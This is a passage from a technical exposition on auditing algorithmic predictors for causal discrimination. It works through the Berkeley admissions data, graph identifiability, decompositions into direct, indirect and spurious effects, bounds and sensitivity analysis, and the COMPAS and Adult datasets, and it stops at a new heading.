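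One can therefore define the absence of a direct effect in two ways. The strong version requires that no applicant's decision would change, which is equivalent to having no arrow from sex to the decision. The weak version requires only that no department's admission rate would change. Bhadane and colleagues prove that both versions allow exactly the joint distributions that satisfy the inequalities, so an auditor cannot get a better test by switching definitions.

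Assuming faithfulness would sometimes allow confirmation. If men and women had exactly the same admission rate within every department, faithfulness would rule out both a direct effect and a hidden common cause of choice and admission, since either would normally produce a difference. Berkeley's largest departments do not meet that condition. *A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that the difference in department 1, in favour of women, is statistically significant. Either a direct effect or a hidden common cause could explain this difference, and both explanations are compatible with faithfulness.

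Refutation is also limited, because a violation shows only that the claim of no direct effect or at least one of the assumptions is false. Suppose discouragement at school kept all but the best-prepared women from applying to graduate school, while men applied whatever their preparation. The women who applied would then be better prepared on average than the men, even if men and women in general were equally prepared. Even committees that ignored sex could produce a violation. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that their data may suffer from such selection, but note that it would not change their verdict. The data already had too many possible explanations to settle the question, and allowing for selection adds more.

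Some evidence about the direct effect at Berkeley comes from outside the table. Pearl and Mackenzie quote Bickel as writing that, in most cases where women were favoured, the committees appeared to be trying to overcome long-standing shortages of women in their fields. If Bickel was right, some departments took sex into account, in women's favour. Someone could learn this by asking the committees, but not from the counts of applicants and admissions.

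### Why the theorem still holds

The instrumental-variable inequality is an observational criterion. If the data violate it and the assumptions hold, the graph contains the arrow A → R, so the decision exhibits unresolved discrimination no matter which variables people accept as resolving. This may seem to contradict Theorem 1 of Kilbertus and colleagues.

But the theorem rules out only a criterion that is right in every case. It doesn't rule out this test, which sometimes detects discrimination and otherwise leaves the question open. The test's conclusion also depends on the assumption that sex and admission share no hidden cause, as well as on the joint distribution. Without that assumption, a model with such a cause and no arrow A → R could reproduce any violation.

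The profiling world and the wealth world illustrate the cases that the test leaves open. With Y as the resolving variable, R~ exhibits unresolved discrimination only in the wealth world. To apply the inequality, let Y take the place of department choice and let R = 1 if the lender approves the applicant, using a cutoff of zero. The largest sum is then

P(Y = 1, R = 1 | A = 1) + P(Y = 1, R = 0 | A = −1) = 0.74 + 0.02 = 0.76.

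The inequality must hold in the profiling world because the score has no unresolved path there. The wealth world produces the same data, so the inequality must hold there too.

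## Causal assumptions that decide the question

Every pair of models so far has depended on a hidden common cause, a feature that influences A, or influences that cancel exactly. An auditor with good reason to rule out such cases can learn more from the same data.

| What the auditor assumes | What the auditor can then find out |
|---|---|
| A has no causes, recorded or hidden | The total effect of A on the score |
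| Which features A could influence, and that the only hidden common causes are those of A and the other features | How much of the gap between groups is direct, indirect or spurious |
| A has no causes in the graph, there are no hidden common causes, and faithfulness holds | Whether unresolved discrimination exists |
| The whole graph, with no hidden common causes | Whether unresolved discrimination exists, and how large the influence is |
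| The structural equations | What would have happened to each person |

The assumptions become stronger down the table, except that the second and third rows are hard to compare. The second requires more knowledge of the features, while the third requires faithfulness.

### When the auditor knows the graph

If the auditor knows the graph, including the predictor's inputs, and people have agreed on the resolving variables, the auditor can check for unresolved discrimination without any data. The auditor deletes the resolving variables and their arrows from the graph, then follows the remaining arrows from A. If they lead to R, the predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination.

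Data are useful for measuring how large the influence is. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, use a measure that Salimi and colleagues introduced in 2019. It compares

P(R | do(A = a), do(E = e))

for different values of a, where E stands for the resolving variables, which they call admissible attributes. In other words, it changes the protected attribute while holding everything acceptable fixed. If there are no hidden common causes, the auditor can calculate this from the joint distribution. One writes that distribution as a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes, drops the factors for A and E, and sets A and E to the chosen values in the others.

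The profiling and wealth worlds produce the same data and the same score R~, which equals the record X2, but group membership affects that score in opposite directions because the causal graphs differ. In the profiling world, moving everyone from group −1 to group 1 with the resolving variable X1 held fixed raises the average score by 1.52, because more people become reliable and the record reflects reliability. In the wealth world, the same change lowers every score by 2, because the record is wealth minus A.

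### Three assumptions that settle whether a path exists

Few auditors know the whole graph. To find out whether unresolved discrimination exists, they can manage with three assumptions:

- No recorded variable influences A.
- No hidden variable influences two or more of the recorded ones.
- The joint distribution of A and the features is faithful to the causal graph.

The people in the data must also represent the population that the graph describes, so that selection does not create misleading associations.

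The second and third assumptions let the auditor learn part of the graph from the data. An arrow joins two variables exactly when they stay dependent whatever else one conditions on. The auditor can also work out the direction of some arrows. Suppose that arrows join B and C, and C and D, but no arrow joins B and D. If both arrows point into C, then C is called a collider, and any set of variables that makes B and D independent must exclude C. If the arrows point any other way, every such set must include C. The auditor can therefore tell from the data which of these middle variables are colliders. Two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders of this kind, though their other arrows may point in different directions.

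Now suppose that the true graph contains a directed path from A to some feature that avoids every resolving variable. Choose a shortest such path:

A → V1 → V2 → … → Vk.

The same path must exist in every Markov equivalent graph in which A has no causes, for the following reasons.

1. The path has no shortcuts. An arrow between two variables that are not neighbours on the path would point either forwards or backwards. A forward arrow would create a shorter path, which would still avoid the resolving variables because it would use only variables from the original one. A backward arrow would create a cycle, which causal graphs do not allow.
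2. The first arrow can point only one way. Every equivalent graph joins A and V1, and since A has no causes, the arrow must be A → V1.
3. Each later arrow then has only one possible direction. Because there are no shortcuts, no arrow joins A and V2. If an equivalent graph contained V2 → V1, then V1 would be a collider between A and V2. The true graph has no collider there, so the arrow must be V1 → V2. Repeating this step with V1, V2 and V3 gives V2 → V3, and so on to the end of the path.

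The same argument works starting from any of the other graphs, so none of them can contain an unresolved path to a feature that has no such path in the true graph. The auditor can therefore get the answer from any graph that fits the data and the assumptions.

The predictor R is easy to add to the causal graph because its code shows which inputs it uses. R exhibits unresolved discrimination if it uses A, or if at least one of its non-resolving inputs exhibits unresolved discrimination. The auditor draws the arrows into R from the code, so this step does not require the distribution of R to be faithful to the graph, a condition that optimal scores routinely violate. Faithfulness becomes a problem again if some of the features are themselves optimal scores from another company.

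Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* that if A has no causes in the graph, every other variable is influenced by A either in all the equivalent graphs or in none. A designer who wants to use only features that A does not influence can therefore choose them without knowing which of these graphs is the true one. The proof does not cover resolving variables, but they add little difficulty, because shortening a path cannot put a resolving variable on it.

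None of the three assumptions can simply be dropped, as the earlier examples show:

- Without the first, the lending table fits both the graph in which marriage affects income and the graph in which income affects marriage. Both graphs satisfy the other two assumptions.
- Without the second, the religion table fits both the hiring world and the region world. Neither contains a recorded cause of religion, and the table is faithful to both graphs.
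- Without the third, the same data fit the profiling world and the wealth world. With Y as the resolving variable, R~ exhibits unresolved discrimination only in the wealth world.

The first assumption is easier to defend for sex than for religion or marital status. The second is the hardest to satisfy in practice, because an auditor would have to record every variable that influences two others.

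### When A might have causes, and when the sample is small

Without the first assumption, an auditor may still get answers about some features. Zuo and colleagues sort features into those that A definitely influences, those it definitely does not, and those it possibly does. To classify a feature T, they look at the variables next to A on possible directed paths to T that have no shortcuts. A definitely influences T if there is a known arrow from A to one of these neighbours, or if two of the neighbours have no arrow between them. In the second case, if both pointed into A, then A would be a collider, which would be detectable in the data. So A must point to at least one of them, and by the no-shortcut argument its influence continues to T. In the lending example, income is the only neighbour and its arrow could point either way, so marriage only possibly influences income.

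They also tried their method on records of 395 students, with sex as the protected attribute and a mathematics grade as the outcome. They assumed that sex has no causes, and in the graph they learned from the data, sex influenced only study time, going out, and weekday and weekend drinking. Leaving out sex and these four features raised the model's typical error only slightly, from 3.49 to 3.51. The finding that sex influences nothing else in the data depends on the second and third assumptions.

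Estimating a graph from a limited sample introduces further errors. In simulations with random graphs, predictors built from definitely uninfluenced features were perfectly fair when the researchers started from the correct set of equivalent graphs. When the researchers estimated that set from samples of 1,000, the predictors retained between a quarter and two-fifths of an unrestricted model's unfairness. *Local Causal Discovery with Background Knowledge* (2024) proposes learning only the part of the graph around the variable of interest, which leaves fewer opportunities for error.

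In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) measured how much background knowledge makes an audit more stable. They simulated a protected attribute, A, and two features, resampled the data 100 times, and collected every possible graph their algorithm returned, 327 in total counting repeats. When they required A to come before the features, the total fell to 109, close to one per sample. The variance of counterfactual scores across graphs fell from 0.0126 to 0.0006 for a logistic regression, but only from 0.028 to 0.018 for a random forest. When they instead forbade an arrow from A to one of the features, there was more disagreement among the graphs than with no restrictions.

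### A path of unknown size

The three assumptions settle whether an unresolved path exists, but they may leave the size of its influence open. Suppose an employer scores applicants by an aptitude test and accepts training as a resolving variable. Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, and suppose that the data fit these equations, with independent normal noise:

- Training = A + noise.
- Test = 2 × training − A + noise.

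On average, men have one more unit of training than women and score one point higher on the test. Among people with the same training, men score one point lower.

If training improves test results, as the equations suggest, then being male lowers the score by one point when training is held fixed. But the same data would arise if the test came first and its results helped determine who received training. Fixing someone's training would then not affect their test result, and being male would raise the score by one point. Both graphs contain the unresolved path from A through the test to the score, but it favors women in the first and men in the second.

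The later paper by Zuo and colleagues shows that, in general, the data determine the effect if and only if no arrow of unknown direction joins A or a resolving variable to any of the other variables. In the example, the arrow between training and the test violates this condition. If nobody accepted training as resolving, the total effect of sex on the test would be one point in men's favour in both graphs.

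### The standard fairness model

Plečko and Bareinboim propose a simpler model for auditors who cannot draw the whole graph but know which features the protected attribute could influence. They call it the standard fairness model. It divides the features into mediators W, which A may influence, and confounders Z, which A does not influence. The possible arrows are

- A → W, A → R and W → R
- Z → W and Z → R.

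A and Z may also share hidden causes, but no other hidden variable may influence more than one of A, Z, W and R. The model's assumptions are about the arrows and hidden causes it leaves out, so the arrows it includes need not all exist.

In the example of the COMPAS risk tool, Z contains sex and age, and W contains juvenile offences, previous offences and the severity of the charge. The auditor does not need to know how juvenile offences affect later ones, because arrows within W or within Z do not change the effects the model is meant to measure.

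A gap between groups can then have three parts. The direct part comes from A's own influence on the decision, and the indirect part comes from its influence through the mediators. The spurious part comes from the association between A and Z, for example because one group is younger on average. To calculate them, let r(a, z, w) be P(R = 1 | A = a, Z = z, W = w), and add the following over all values of z and w:

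- Direct: P(z | A = 0) × P(w | A = 0, z) × [r(1, z, w) − r(0, z, w)]
- Indirect: P(z | A = 0) × [P(w | A = 1, z) − P(w | A = 0, z)] × r(1, z, w)
- Spurious: [P(z | A = 1) − P(z | A = 0)] × P(w | A = 1, z) × r(1, z, w)

The direct part is the change in the approval rate when people in group 0 are changed only in that the decision-maker treats them as members of group 1. The indirect part is the change when their mediators then also take the values they would have in group 1, and the spurious part is the change when their confounders are then replaced with those of group 1. The intermediate rates cancel in the sum of the three parts, which leaves the difference in approval rates, P(R = 1 | A = 1) − P(R = 1 | A = 0).

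The parts add up in this way for any data, even if the model is wrong, but interpreting them causally requires the model's assumptions about hidden causes. If preparation influenced both department choice and admission, as in Kruskal's objection to the Berkeley study, the first line would mix discrimination with differences in preparation. The calculation also requires comparable people in both groups. For the confounders, Plečko and Bareinboim require that neither group's share be close to zero at any value of Z. The direct part needs a similar condition for the mediators, because if no man ever applied to some department, the data could not show how that department would treat a man.

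How this relates to unresolved discrimination depends on which mediators are resolving. If all of them are, only the direct arrow can produce unresolved discrimination. If none are, the indirect paths can too. If only some are accepted as resolving, the auditor has to split W and learn more about the graph. The spurious part never counts as unresolved discrimination, because it does not arise through a directed path from A. But Plečko and Bareinboim argue that the legal doctrine of disparate impact is concerned with spurious disparities as well as indirect ones.

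### A worked example

Suppose a university has two departments. The first admits 60% of its applicants and the second admits 20%, whatever their sex. Of the men who apply to the university, 80% choose the first department, compared with 20% of the women. The overall admission rates are then

- men: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%
- women: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%.

There are no confounders in this example, so the spurious part is zero. The direct part is also zero, since each department admits men and women at the same rate. The indirect part is (0.8 − 0.2) × 60 + (0.2 − 0.8) × 20 = 24 percentage points, which is the whole gap. Those 24 points count as unresolved discrimination only if department choice is not a resolving variable.

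A court that saw only the 52% and 28% figures could not reach this conclusion. Plečko and Bareinboim describe two universities where the admission rate is 14 percentage points higher for men than for women. One ignores sex, but men more often choose the department that is easier to get into. The other ignores department and favours men directly. Data on department choice would let the court tell them apart, provided it accepted the model's assumptions.

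### Opposite biases that cancel out

A direct effect of zero can hide opposite biases, much as the campus-wide measure hid them for machismatics and social warfare. Suppose applicants choose departments as before, but admission rates are now as follows:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 80% | 60% |
| Department 2 | 15% | 20% |

The university admits 67% of men and 28% of women, a gap of 39 points. The first department favours men by 20 points and the second favours women by 5. Only 20% of women apply to the first, so the direct part of the gap is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 5 = 0, and the formulas attribute the whole gap to department choice.

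Averaging over the men's choices instead gives a direct effect of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 15 points, which leaves 24 points for department choice. An auditor who reported only the average over women's choices would miss a bias that affects most male applicants.

Biases can also cancel when averaged over a confounder such as age. In a hiring example by Plečko and Bareinboim, a company raises the chance of a job offer by 20 points for men under 40 and for women over 40. The average direct effect of being male is zero. Among women it is 3.6 points, because slightly more of them are young. But being male raises the chance of an offer by 20 points for people under 40 and lowers it by 20 points for people over 40. Under the standard fairness model, an auditor can calculate all of these figures, so there is little reason to report only the average.

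### When a statistical criterion can replace a causal one

With enough causal knowledge, an auditor can sometimes rely on a simple observational criterion. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) argue that in each of three situations, one of the familiar criteria is equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

| Why A and Y are associated in the data | Example | Equivalent criterion |
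|---|---|---|
| Measurement error: A affects the recorded label but not the true one | Police are more likely to record crimes by one group | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label: A and Y affect who is in the data | Rich people and sick people are more likely to have a laboratory test | Equalized odds |
| Selection on predictors: A and X affect who is in the data | A bank's customers differ from the general population | Calibration by group |

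A counterfactually fair score can use only the part of the features that A does not influence. With measurement error, this part has no connection to A, so the score is independent of A. With selection on the label, it is connected to A only through Y, so the score is independent of A given Y. With selection on predictors, A is connected to Y only through this part of the features, so A gives no further information about Y once that part is known.

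The reverse direction requires faithfulness. Without it, a score could meet a criterion because two influences happened to cancel. Anthis and Veitch also assume that A shares no causes with the features or the label, and that the association between A and Y is "purely spurious", meaning that for people with the same A, the features A influences add no information about Y beyond what the other features provide.

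The bank's lending table illustrates the third situation. Suppose marital status and income are unrelated in the general population, but married people with high incomes are especially likely to choose this bank. Then marriage does not affect the income score, so the score is counterfactually fair as well as calibrated. If marriage raises income instead, the same score is still calibrated but is not counterfactually fair. The bank can use calibration to test for counterfactual fairness only if it already knows which explanation is right.

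The equivalence with calibration also requires the score to preserve everything that the permitted features reveal about repayment. Suppose the bank approves everyone with a high income and a random half of those with a low income. If marriage has no influence on income, these decisions are counterfactually fair. But they are not calibrated, because 87% of the approved married borrowers would repay, compared with 77% of the approved unmarried ones.

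Anthis and Veitch added a simulated protected attribute to a standard income dataset and created each of three types of bias. For each type, their counterfactually fair predictor came within 0.005 of satisfying the matching criterion, while its violations of the other criteria ranged from 0.08 to 0.82. This supports one direction of the claim, that counterfactually fair predictors meet the matching criterion, but the experiment did not test whether predictors that meet the criterion are counterfactually fair.

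### Does counterfactual fairness reduce to demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, which Bhadane and colleagues proved for the Berkeley graph. Rosenblatt and Witter's proof assumes that the hidden traits that shape a person's features are independent of A. If changing A would leave everyone's prediction the same, and both groups have the same mixture of hidden traits, then both groups must receive the same distribution of predictions. Under that assumption, an auditor who finds a violation of demographic parity can conclude that the predictor is not counterfactually fair.

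If income affects marriage, the assumption fails, and the bank's income score is counterfactually fair but fails demographic parity. Silva, who helped introduce counterfactual fairness, makes the same point with causal graphs in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024).

The second half of the claim is more controversial. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that anyone can make a predictor that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair with a trivial change. They define the hidden trait U as the prediction. Demographic parity makes U independent of A, and a predictor that outputs U does not change when A changes.

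This proof works only because Rosenblatt and Witter choose the causal model to fit the predictor. Suppose an employer hires the best-qualified tenth of men and a random tenth of women. Demographic parity holds, and the construction would treat "being hired" as a hidden trait that has nothing to do with sex. But under any ordinary account of the employer's behavior, many qualified women would have got the job if they had been men. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that Nilforoshan and colleagues had shown that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone specifies the causal model. The second theorem is therefore of little help to an auditor, who needs to know about the process that actually produced the data.

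Silva gives a counterexample in which A has no causes and shares none with the features. Each person has two potential values of a feature: X0, the value they would have with A = 0, and X1, the value they would have with A = 1. Across the population, X0 and X1 have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The predictor standardizes the feature within each group:

R = (X − mean of X in the person's group) / (standard deviation of X in that group).

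Both groups then have the same distribution of scores, so demographic parity holds. But people in group 0 with a score of r would have scored ρr on average in group 1, with a variance of 1 − ρ². If ρ is 0.5, people with a score of 2 would have scored only 1 on average. The predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ is 1, and no data can reveal ρ, because we never observe both X0 and X1 for the same person. Even an experiment that assigned A at random would reveal only one of the two values for each person.

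Plečko and Bareinboim show that knowing the whole graph does not help either. In their example, sex (A = 1 for men) affects both an employee's performance W and their salary, which equals A + W plus noise. Let U be a personal trait, normally distributed around zero. In one model, W is U for women and U − 1 for men, so changing someone's sex would leave their salary the same. In the other, W is U for women and −U − 1 for men, so an employee with U = 1 would earn two units less as a man than as a woman. The two models have the same graph, and they produce the same data because U and −U have the same distribution.

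Silva accepts that demographic parity can imply counterfactual fairness under strong assumptions about the equations. The earlier score R = X − A, with X = A + N, satisfies both criteria only because each person's N stays the same when A changes. If N could also change, the score might satisfy only demographic parity.

Unresolved discrimination concerns causal paths rather than what would have happened to each individual, so it does not depend on the correlation ρ. Silva's standardized score exhibits unresolved discrimination because it uses A directly.

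## Bounds, sensitivity analysis and disagreement between causal models

An auditor may believe some causal assumptions and doubt others. The data then fit several causal models that imply different answers. The auditor can report the whole range of answers instead of choosing one model.

That range can be very wide. In the lending table, 400 of the 1,000 borrowers are married and have high incomes. They would still have high incomes if everyone were married, but nobody knows how many of the 500 unmarried borrowers would. It could be all of them or none. The share with high incomes, and so with high scores, would be between 40% and 90% if everyone were married. By the same reasoning, it would be between 20% and 70% if nobody were. The effect of marriage on the share with high scores could therefore be anything from −30 to +70 percentage points.

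Statisticians call this approach partial identification. The bounds are the smallest and largest values in any model that fits both the data and the assumptions. The limits on the direct effect of sex in Berkeley's departments were such bounds. With two groups, a yes-or-no outcome and no assumptions about causes, the range for the total effect is always 100 points wide and includes zero. Each assumption rules out some models, so it can narrow the range but never widen it. If we assume there are no hidden common causes, only two values remain in the lending example, 40 points if marriage affects income and zero if income affects marriage.

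### An algorithm that returns an interval

Bounds are harder to calculate with more variables. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, propose an algorithm for data in which every variable has a finite number of values. It has four steps:

1. Learn the candidate graphs. A procedure called Fast Causal Inference (FCI) tests which variables are independent given others and finds the graphs that fit the results, including graphs with hidden common causes.
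2. Drop the graphs that domain knowledge excludes, such as any in which a person's criminal record affects their race.
3. For each remaining graph, sample thousands of causal models that fit the data.
4. Calculate the fairness measure in every sampled model, sort the results, and cut off 2.5% at each end.

The third step is possible when the recorded variables have finitely many values, even though a hidden variable could have any number of values and affect the others in any way. The recorded variables can then respond to one another in only finitely many ways, and a hidden variable matters only through these responses. Rho and colleagues prove that the number of states it needs is at most one more than the number of possible combinations of values of the recorded variables it is tied to in the graph. For four yes-or-no variables, the limit is 2⁴ + 1 = 17 states. The algorithm gives each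 person in the data one of these states and adjusts the equations to match the records. It then redraws the states and their probabilities, and repeats this thousands of times.

In a simulation with 50,000 people, the intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects. These 95% intervals differ from an ordinary margin of error because the share of sampled models in each part of the interval depends partly on the probabilities the analyst started with. More data would not remove this dependence, since the data give no reason to prefer one model over another that fits equally well. An auditor who wants the worst case can instead use the lowest and highest sampled values, as Rho and colleagues suggest, although a limited number of samples may miss the extremes.

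### The intervals for COMPAS

Rho and colleagues applied the algorithm to ProPublica's data on COMPAS. They looked at the chance of a high score (above 5 out of 10) and used two facts about each defendant: whether the charge was a felony and whether there were more than two prior offences. Only one graph survived the second step for each protected attribute. The table gives the 95% intervals in percentage points.

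| Protected attribute | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (African-American or not) | 0, from the graph | 0, from the graph | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Age (over 30 or under 30) | 3.3 to 45.1 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Sex (male or female) | 0, from the graph | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

The direct effect for age is the effect of treating defendants over 30 as if they were under 30, so a positive number means that being under 30 raises the score. The comparison runs in the opposite direction in the other columns. Three intervals exclude zero, those for the spurious effect of race and for the direct and indirect effects of age.

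The interval for race is the narrowest, but it provides the least information about causes. The graph contains no directed path from race to the score, not even through prior offences, so changing people's race would leave every score the same, and the spurious effect must equal the observed gap of 25.4 points. The interval's width comes from sampling error and the randomness of the algorithm. The graph already assumed the important causal claim, that race does not influence the score. If the graph is right, the score shows no unresolved discrimination by race, whichever variables people accept as resolving. Rho and colleagues accept that COMPAS then satisfies counterfactual fairness for race, but they still consider the spurious effect unfair, because an algorithm could infer something like a defendant's postcode and use it to the disadvantage of African-Americans.

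Valério and colleagues used the same court records and reached a very different conclusion. They trained their own classifiers to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, without giving them race as an input. When they changed white defendants to black in their causal models, between 27% and 42% of the low-risk predictions became high-risk, depending on the classifier. The interval around each figure was at most five percentage points wide.

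The two analyses examine different predictors and make different assumptions about race and prior offences. Valério and colleagues assume that there are no hidden variables and that race comes before a person's record, so any association between the two that age and sex do not explain must come from an influence of race. Rho and colleagues allow for a hidden common cause, such as where someone lives, and their final graph uses one to explain the association. Both intervals are narrow because each group decided how to explain the association before calculating anything.

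The results for age are hard to reconcile. When Rho and colleagues change defendants' age from under 30 to over 30 and keep their records the same, the interval for the change in high scores is −23.5 to +0.1 points, which just includes zero, although they describe the effect as negative. Averaged over all defendants, the effect of the same direct path is between −0.4 and +9.8 points, a mostly positive range. These calculations cover different groups of people, so they need not contradict each other, but an auditor should not rely on the sign of any one of them.

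An interval that includes zero can still be useful. If the graph is right, the indirect effect of sex is probably no more than about 17 points, which would reassure an auditor who was worried about an effect of 30. An interval is too wide when it includes both effects the auditor would accept and effects that would require action. The interval for the spurious effect of age, from −26 to +32 points, is too wide for almost any purpose.

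### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Bounds that allow for any hidden cause are often too wide to be useful, but it is often hard to believe that there are no hidden causes. Sensitivity analysis limits the strength of hidden causes and is used to calculate how strong they would have to be to change the verdict. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. A researcher calculates how strong an unknown factor would have to be to explain an effect away, and experts judge whether a factor that strong is plausible.

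In the earlier example of religion and income, region can explain the whole 60-point gap in high incomes only if its links with religion and with income multiply to 0.6. A link here is the probability that two variables match minus the probability that they don't. Since neither link can be greater than 1, both must be at least 0.6, which means that region must match religion for at least 80% of people and income for at least 80%. If a census shows that region matches religion for only 70%, we can rule out region as the explanation for the whole gap, even if the bank never recorded where its borrowers live.

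### The law school and NHS examples

Kilbertus and colleagues developed a sensitivity analysis for counterfactual fairness, which Kilbertus also presents in the 2021 thesis. In their first example, a law school predicts students' first-year grades from their earlier grades G and admission test scores L. In its simplest form, the assumed model is

G = αA + N₁ and L = βA + γG + N₂,

where A is race. The predictor uses only estimates of the noise terms N₁ and N₂, which race does not influence. But something unrecorded, such as help from parents, might affect both grades and test scores and make the noise terms correlated. The method tests how much this would matter:

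1. Fit the equations as if the noise terms were independent, and train the predictor.
2. Choose a correlation between the noise terms and fit the equations again.
3. Use the new equations to calculate what each student's grades and test score would have been if the student had been of another race.
4. Give these values to the original predictor, and take the average squared change in its predictions as the measure of unfairness.
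5. Repeat this for other correlations, and ask experts which ones are plausible.

For the law school, unfairness rose noticeably as the correlation moved away from zero, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, then rose again. The second example used a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) to predict their health from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organization. Race was again the protected attribute. Three noise terms could be correlated in this example, so an optimizer searched for the combination that produced the most unfairness, and the curve had much the same shape.

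It is doubtful how much of this unfairness comes from hidden causes. Suppose that in reality G = A + N₁ and L = N₂, where both noise terms have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Someone who assumed no correlation would wrongly estimate that

L = 0.5G − 0.5A + noise.

The predictor would then use L − 0.5G + 0.5A as its estimate of N₂. If A increases by 1, G also increases by 1 and L stays the same, so the estimate changes by −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The two mistakes cancel, so the predictor is still counterfactually fair. The same happens with any correlation in a linear model like this one, because race shares no hidden causes with the features and the data therefore determine race's total effect on them.

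Kilbertus and colleagues fitted curves instead of straight lines and penalized large coefficients, which can disturb the cancellation. They suspected that a misspecified model caused the first rise in the law school curve and numerical instability caused the last. They also report that unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors in both examples. But for the ordinary predictors, they measured how far the predictions were from the fair predictor's, not how much they would change with a person's race, so the comparison means little.

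A hidden cause of grades and test scores would matter more to someone who objected to only some paths. In the example above, race does not affect test scores, but the fitted equation makes it look as if race affects them both directly and through earlier grades.

### Hidden causes that involve the protected attribute

In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) consider hidden causes that the protected attribute shares with the confounders, the mediators or the outcome in the standard fairness model. They limit the strength of these causes with a number Γ ≥ 1. Among people with the same confounders, learning someone's hidden trait can multiply or divide the odds that they belong to a particular group by at most Γ. If Γ = 1, learning the trait does not change those odds.

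For example, suppose half of a set of otherwise similar defendants are white, and 30% of the whole set have unstable housing. With Γ = 2, the share of white defendants with unstable housing could be from 20% to 40%. Schröder and colleagues derive bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects for any chosen Γ, and show that no narrower bounds would be valid.

They also train predictors to keep these bounds close to zero. The table shows the average bounds for one simulated dataset with a hidden cause.

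| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only for accuracy | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Trained to be fair, assuming no hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Trained to keep the bounds near zero | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

In a study of American prisoners convicted of drug offences, a predictor trained only for accuracy predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while the predictor trained on the bounds predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in these data, so the study cannot confirm that the second predictor is fair.

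In the simulations, the bounds contained the true effects only when Γ was large enough, and an auditor cannot tell from the data how large that is. The auditor can avoid picking a single value by reporting the smallest Γ at which the interval includes zero. Experts can then discuss whether any unrecorded trait is linked to race that strongly.

The method would not address Kruskal's objection to the Berkeley study, though, because every hidden cause that Schröder and colleagues consider involves the protected attribute. Preparation could influence both department choice and admission without being connected to sex.

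### When the data themselves are wrong

All these methods take the recorded data at face value. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, apply sensitivity analysis to errors in the data. They looked for three problems in 14 standard fairness datasets:

- The label is a poor substitute for the outcome of interest, as when an employer uses biased performance reviews to measure how good its employees are.
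- Some people are missing, such as applicants who never got a loan.
- The institution's own policies affect the outcome, as when a bank charges some borrowers higher interest and makes them more likely to default.

Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. In one test, Fawkes and colleagues used the UCI Adult dataset of American census records and a predictor of high income trained to satisfy equalized odds. They assumed that up to 5% of the labels could be wrong and up to 5% of people could be missing. Under those assumptions, the true violation of equalized odds could reach its maximum possible value.

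This happens because the errors might all fall on a small group. Suppose women labeled as having high incomes make up 4% of a dataset. If 5% of the labels may be wrong, all of these women might really have low incomes. The women who do have high incomes might be a few who were labeled as having low incomes, and the predictor might have been right about all of them or none of them. Its true positive rate for women could be anything from 0% to 100%. Demographic parity is less fragile because it doesn't use the label.

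An added assumption can make bounds like these much narrower, but Fawkes and colleagues warn that this can be dangerously misleading. In the COMPAS data, the label records whether police caught someone reoffending, so it misses those who reoffended without getting caught. Suppose that no innocent person has a recorded offence and that, within each racial group, a reoffender's chance of getting caught does not depend on their features. Those caught are then a representative sample of the group's reoffenders, and the data determine exactly how often the tool rated reoffenders as low risk. But if police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others, this precise answer may be wrong. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with few assumptions and adding more, so that analysts can see which ones the result depends on.

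### Three graphs from one dataset

Auditors who learn their graph from data also have to choose a learning procedure. *Causal Humility* compares three on the Adult dataset, with income above $50,000 as the outcome and race, sex, age and marital status as the attributes of interest.

| Procedure | How it works | Paths to income |
|---|---|---|
| PC (Peter–Clark) | Tests for independence, assuming no hidden common causes | Sex has a direct path and several indirect ones, through variables such as marital status and working hours |
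| GES (greedy equivalence search) | Searches for the graph with the best balance of fit and simplicity, assuming no hidden common causes | Sex has a direct path, but race has none |
| FCI | Tests for independence, allowing hidden common causes | Marital status has a path, but the paths from race, sex and age remain unresolved |

No attribute has a fully directed path to income in all three graphs. FCI allows for hidden common causes, which PC assumes do not exist, so FCI can leave the influence of sex open without contradicting PC. The disagreement between PC and GES is more worrying. If their assumptions were true, both would find the same class of graphs with enough data. At least one of them is therefore wrong, either because the sample is too small or because an assumption is false.

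These graphs describe how people come to have high incomes, and a predictor of income would be an additional variable. If PC's graph is right, a predictor that used working hours but not sex would still have a path from sex to its score.

A missing path is also weak evidence that an influence does not exist. The Adult data, for example, contain nothing about inherited wealth or unequal access to education. *Causal Humility* therefore distinguishes between reporting that a particular analysis found no path from race to income and claiming that race does not affect income.

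### Why agreement between graphs can mislead

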